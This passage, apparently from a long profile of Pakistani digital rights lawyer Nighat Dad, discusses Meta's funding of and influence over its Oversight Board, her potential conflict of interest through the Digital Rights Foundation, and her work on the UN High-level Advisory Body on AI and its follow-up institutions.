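Meta's labelling of AI content shows how long a Board recommendation can take to have an effect. In February 2024 the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave up a misleadingly edited video of President Biden, but urged the company to rewrite its rules on manipulated media. Meta agreed that year to change how it labels AI-generated and altered content. In March 2026, in a case about an AI video of the conflict between Israel and Iran, the Board found the labels "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the amount of AI content and the speed at which it spreads. In *Board Calls for New Rules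 on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, it asked for a separate set of rules. Meta said it would make the changes when technically and operationally possible, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

Critics have asked since the Board began how a body that Meta funds can hold Meta to account. The Board's main answer is its legal structure. Meta puts money into a trust and cannot take it back. The trust owns a company that employs the staff and pays the members every quarter. Meta cannot dismiss a member, and the trustees can do so only for a breach of the code of conduct, not for a decision about content.

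This protects the Board from punishment for a particular ruling, but it does not guarantee that Meta will keep paying. Meta committed $130 million at the start, $150 million in 2022, and, in 2024, at least $30 million a year for three years. In May 2026 Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would fund the Board through 2028. He praised the company for accepting a level of public scrutiny that others had not, but did not give the amount. MediaPost, citing Reuters, put it at $13 million. If that has to cover all of 2028, it is less than half the previous annual minimum.

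Meta also has a say in how the Board changes. According to Cris Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, members want to advise companies that make generative AI, but Meta has not moved ahead with the changes to the Board's legal documents that this would require. The bylaws also require Meta's consent for any change to how the Board reviews cases. But Meta cannot remove a power it has already given the Board unless two-thirds of the members agree.

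The funding does not seem to have deterred the Board from criticising Meta. In April 2025 it sharply criticised the company for ending fact-checking in the United States and loosening its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reported that the co-chairs criticised the company again in October 2026, over moderation errors involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil. Quieter influence would be harder to detect. Just Security's *Facebook Bylaws for Takedown Oversight Board*, an early analysis, argued that an open attempt to weaken the Board would cause an enormous backlash, but that some of the important problems would probably never become public.

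A more serious problem is that Meta can pay for criticism and then ignore it. In 2026 WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, cited the 2024 deepfake case when it warned that "strong decisions do not automatically translate into action". The Board has now reached much the same conclusion about that case.

### Dad's conflict of interest

Dad also runs DRF, which reports content to Meta as a trusted partner and tries to change the company's rules, partly by submitting comments when the Board asks for public views on a case.

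The bylaws allow members to work for advocacy organisations that regularly comment on Meta's policies, but these members must disclose it and must step aside "when appropriate" from matters that relate to the organisation's interests or positions. The director or the co-chairs can also identify a conflict. Another member, Julie Owono, also runs a digital rights group, Internet Sans Frontières. Without such members, the Board would know much less about what happens to users outside the United States and Europe.

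In June 2026, the Board decided a case about an eight-second Instagram video of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A friend of hers said the video was made with AI and impersonated her without her consent. Meta's automated system flagged it and two users reported it, but no one at the company looked at it until the Board asked about it. Meta then left it up but restricted it to adults. The company said it had no sign that the video showed a real person, because the woman had not reported it herself, but she had already closed her account.

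In February, Digital Rights Foundation's *Board to Address Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026) had urged the Board to treat the case as one about consent, not nudity. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. Its decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, names DRF and cites its comment eight times, more than any of the other 12 comments. It quotes DRF's argument that an age restriction can amount to "a de facto dismissal" of the complaint. The Board also agreed with DRF that AI impersonation of this kind is non-consensual by default and that Meta's reporting forms need a separate category for it.

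This is weak evidence of favouritism, though it looks awkward. The Board had recommended a similar approach to consent in 2024, and experts it consulted in March 2026 made many of the same points. It also did not adopt the proposal that would have helped DRF most directly, priority channels for trusted partners. The Board thought reports from such organisations would do little to establish a lack of consent, given the volume of this material. It instead recommended letting users name friends or relatives who can report for them.

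The Board should have been more careful with one of DRF's claims, since claims from a member's own organisation need at least as much checking as any others. DRF wrote that its helpline had handled multiple cases in which Pakistani women living in Italy or the UK were victims of honour killings. It gave no number and did not say that AI images had played a part in those deaths, but the Board's summary presents the killings as examples from the helpline's cases of AI-generated abuse. The mistake did not decide the case.

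Dad may have recused herself, but the Board's decision does not mention a recusal, and the Board generally keeps the names of recused members secret. With 20 members and panels of five, the chance that she was on the panel was at most about one in four. But every member can comment and vote on a draft, so choosing the panel at random does not remove the conflict. She does not appear to have addressed the question publicly. The Board could help by stating, without naming the panel, whether members with ties to an organisation took part in a case that cites it. Digital Rights Foundation's *Digital Security Helpline Annual Report 2025* (2026) web page lists a comment on chatbots for 13- to 17-year-olds that DRF has since sent the Board, so the question will come up again.

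The trusted-partner relationship creates a different risk. Dad has a reason to avoid angering Meta, because DRF depends on the company to keep the channel open, and Meta has a reason to please someone who judges it. There is no obvious sign of special treatment, since Facebook and Instagram were slower than TikTok to resolve DRF's reports in 2025, though the platforms may have received different kinds of report.

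Membership also restricts what Dad can do as a lawyer. Anyone who takes part in a lawsuit against Meta, or belongs to a legal team that does, is disqualified from the Board. A woman who wanted to sue the company over how it handled her complaint would have to find another lawyer, and if DRF's own legal team took the case, Dad's seat could be at risk. The code of conduct also treats partisan criticism of politicians as a conflict of interest and forbids members to discuss their Board work with government officials. She can still oppose a cybercrime bill, but she has to keep that work separate from her role on the Board.

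### Her remaining time on the Board

The Oversight Board's latest list of members includes Dad. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years in total. Co-chairs Paolo Carozza and Pamela San Martín write in *Oversight Board Leadership Update* that two other founding members, Helle Thorning-Schmidt and Michael McConnell, are staying on for their "third and final terms". If counted from May 2020, Dad's third term began in May 2026, and her eligibility ends in May 2029. Meta has so far promised to fund the Board only through 2028.

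## The UN advisory body on AI, awards and present roles

On 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named Dad to the new High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts on the international governance of AI. Unlike the Oversight Board, the UN body could only advise.

### Selection and mandate

Governments could nominate members, and the UN also ran a public call for nominations that closed on 31 August 2023. People could nominate themselves, according to the United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The UN sought people with leading expertise in AI governance or in a field that uses AI. Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, or about one in fifty. Since anyone could apply, that ratio is a poor guide to how strong the competition was. It is unclear who nominated Dad.

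The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists a minister from the United Arab Emirates, several government advisers, many professors, Microsoft's head of responsible AI and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. Dad is the only person listed with an organisation in Pakistan. All members served in a personal capacity, so she did not formally represent DRF.

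In the Digital Rights Foundation's *Nighat Dad joins UN Secretary General's High-level Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Dad said she was "excited to bring a global majority world perspective" to the discussions. "Global majority" is her usual term for people in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. She also wanted to address "real-time threats and vulnerabilities" in marginalised communities, meaning harm that technology was already doing, and had seven years of helpline cases to draw on.

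The body's terms of reference gave it one year, which the Secretary-General could extend, and asked only for analysis and recommendations. The body also had to respect the prerogatives of governments and industry. The press release overstated this mandate, saying that members would develop governance mechanisms for states and help to implement them "over the course of years", and Dawn (2023) repeated this. Donors paid for the work, and the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, who was himself a member, provided the staff.

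### The two reports

The body published its interim report in December 2023, less than two months after it began. It proposed that AI governance should include everyone, serve the public interest, develop alongside rules on data, involve companies and civil society as well as states, and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. In UN News' *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI*, Artigas called reaching agreement in such a varied group "definitely a challenge".

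Over the next several months, members consulted more than 500 experts in 18 sessions on subjects including children, gender and human rights. They also received over 250 written submissions and met in person in New York, Geneva and Singapore.

A survey from May 2024 is a rough test of Dad's view that the global majority has a distinct perspective. The UN asked 348 experts from 68 countries how worried they were, on a scale from one to five, that various harms from AI would become much worse within 18 months. On discrimination against marginalised communities, experts from outside the Western group of countries averaged 3.98, compared with 3.79 for Western experts. On human rights violations, the averages were 3.86 and 3.70. Dad would expect differences in this direction, but they are small. The UN also built the invitation list largely from its own contacts and those of the advisory body,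 so the respondents may have had more in common with each other than with people in their own countries.

The UN advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024. Its main criticism was that most countries have no say in global AI governance. The body looked at seven international initiatives, such as the G7 ministers' statement of 2023 and the declaration from the Bletchley AI summit. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. In Asia and the Pacific, Pakistan's regional group, 44 of 54 countries had joined none. The count leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions and purely regional agreements, so it somewhat overstates the exclusion.

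The report made seven recommendations:

- an international scientific panel that would publish a yearly survey of what AI can do and what risks it poses
- a policy dialogue at the UN, twice a year, between governments and other interested groups
- an exchange where standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and look for gaps
- a network of training centres that would offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs
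- a global fund to help countries that cannot afford these things
- a common framework for the data used to train AI
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest

The terms of reference had also raised the possibility of a new international agency for AI. The members decided against recommending one for the time being. They thought that states might need an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement if the risks became more serious, for example if developers were close to building systems that nobody could control. They also acknowledged that a response might come too late if governments wait for the threat to appear.

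### What the UN has carried out

In August 2025, the General Assembly established the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, two of the seven recommendations. The UN's progress on the other five is less clear.

The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and 2 abstentions. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. This is a serious problem for a plan meant to bring all countries together, because many of the companies developing the most advanced AI are American. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, the panel's first report warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth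 of AI.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reported more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Recurring themes included the gap between rich and poor countries and the protection of human rights and children. The second meeting is due in New York in May 2027, according to Fudan University, so the dialogue is meeting less often than the advisory body wanted. Attendance shows that governments are interested, but it is too early to tell whether the meetings will change what they do.

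The advisory body shares the credit for these results. Leila Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the direct product of the body's recommendation. But as the United Nations (2026) noted in announcing the Geneva meeting, governments had also promised the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted only days after the body's final report came out. They must have negotiated most of that text while the body was still working. The interim report and the members' briefings to governments may have influenced the negotiations, but some version of the two institutions might well have emerged anyway.

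### Dad's contribution

The reports do not show what Dad contributed. The final report attributes no passage or proposal to an individual member. According to its text, it has "many authors" and reflects a majority consensus that no member has to endorse in full. Its annex names the two co-chairs and the two co-rapporteurs, Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake, but lists Dad without an office.

Parts of the report fit her stated aims well, especially its argument that people affected by AI should have a say in its governance. But several other members could have argued for this too. Abeba Birhane, for instance, studies bias in the data that companies use to train AI, and other members came from Senegal, Kenya, Egypt and Trinidad. Guterres had also asked for a regionally balanced body.

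Dad's other aim, drawing attention to harm that is already happening, had less effect on the proposals. None of the seven recommendations deals specifically with online harassment or sexual deepfakes. The closest is probably a provision for states to tell each other about AI incidents that their agencies could not handle. An individual woman blackmailed with a fake image would probably not qualify, even if her local police could not help her. Training officials in human rights might help her eventually. Dad may still have raised the subject, since the body met largely in private and its focus on designing international institutions could explain the omission.

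### The end of the advisory body

The advisory body no longer exists. According to the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* page, which describes the body's membership and work in the past tense, Secretary-General António Guterres convened it for 12 months from 26 October 2023. He could have extended it, but there is no sign that he did. Dad's membership therefore ended in October 2024 at the latest.

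Some of her biographies are out of date. In 2026 the World Economic Forum's *Nighat Dad* profile still said that she "contributes to global discussions" through the body, and the Internet Governance Forum's profile said that she serves on the "UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Panel". The second is particularly confusing because that name resembles the new scientific panel's.

Dad does not belong to that panel either. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Bilal Mateen, a physician by training and chief AI officer at the health organisation PATH, as Pakistan's member. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. None of the advisory body's 39 members appears on the panel's list, so Dad's absence is not a judgement on her. The panel's job is to assess research, and most of its members are scientists. Members' terms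 run until February 2029.

### Awards and fellowships

Most of Dad's international honours came before she joined the Oversight Board or the UN body. In May 2015, TIME magazine named her one of six Next Generation Leaders for defending the rights of Pakistanis online, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistani digital rights activist Nighat Dad among Time's Next Generation Leaders*. She was 34 and fighting the cybercrime bill. In 2016 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, gave her its Digital Freedom Award for her work in Pakistan.

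Of Dad's honours, the Human Rights Tulip, also from 2016, has the most obvious practical value because it comes with €100,000, along with a bronze sculpture. The prize money was more than three times the maximum grant from the Internet Society fund to which she had applied the year before. The Dutch foreign minister gives the award each year to a human rights defender who takes an innovative approach. Dawn quoted the minister, Bert Koenders, calling Dad "a pioneer who is working to remove everyday obstacles to internet access".

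The public seems to have had some part in choosing the winner. The Express Tribune's *International recognition* (2016) reported that after the announcement Dad thanked people on Twitter for running a "voting campaign". Two of the accounts she named belonged to daughters of the former prime minister Benazir Bhutto. It is unclear how much the votes counted, or whether a jury narrowed the field before the minister decided, so the campaign may have helped her a great deal or hardly at all.

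The prize money is meant for the winner's human rights work, and at least some of it probably went to the helpline. Liberties' *Nighat Dad Receives Dutch Human Rights Tulip for 2016* mentioned the helpline as a new part of that work, and The Truth International later linked Dutch support for it to the award. The Netherlands announced the prize on 6 November, but the helpline opened on 1 December, before the ceremony in The Hague on 10 December. Unless the Dutch paid early, the prize could have covered the first months of running the service but not the cost of setting it up. There is no public breakdown of how DRF spent the €100,000.

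Dad is also a TED Fellow, a title the conference organisation TED gives to people with unusual projects. IFEX says she became a fellow in 2016, while the World Economic Forum says 2017. The later year is more likely, since she gave her talk at the TEDGlobal conference in 2017. In 2018 the World Economic Forum made her a Young Global Leader, a title for people under 40 whom it considers promising, though its own profile of her doesn't mention the title.

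These honours are good evidence of Dad's reputation abroad, and they probably helped her get later appointments. They are weaker evidence of results, because TIME and the Atlantic Council chose her before the helpline existed, and the Dutch announced their prize before it took its first call.

### Other boards and commissions

Dad was an affiliate of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 she joined the board of the Tor Project, the non-profit that develops the Tor browser, which hides a user's location and browsing from anyone watching the connection. By then she had spent years teaching women to protect themselves from surveillance by relatives and the state.

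In 2018, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders named Dad to its 25-member Information and Democracy Commission. The commission drew up principles for the online spaces where people get their news, and published them that November. Dad joined the council of IFEX in 2023.

Only the Harvard post has a clear end date. Dad may still be on the Tor board and the IFEX council, but the profiles that mention these roles give only the year she joined each.

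### Roles and appearances in 2026

In late 2026, Dad's main posts are executive director of DRF, which used that title for her in a 17 November newsletter, and member of the Oversight Board. She also still represents Meesha Shafi, whose appeal in the defamation case is pending.

In April 2026 Dad spoke at HumanX, a technology conference in San Francisco, on a panel called "Power, Policy, and the AI Race". The other speakers that Digital Rights Foundation listed came from the Council on Foreign Relations, Stanford's Hoover Institution and the news site Axios, all of them American. Dad talked about the growing need for protective frameworks as AI development speeds up.

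She took part in three sessions at the Mozilla Festival in Spain later in the year. According to Digital Rights Foundation, she called for technology shaped by the communities that use it and for "principled engagement with platforms". She has unusual experience of such engagement as both a critic of Meta and a member of its Oversight Board. She also asked for more support for feminist services that already work, citing the helpline because its staff can help callers in their own languages.
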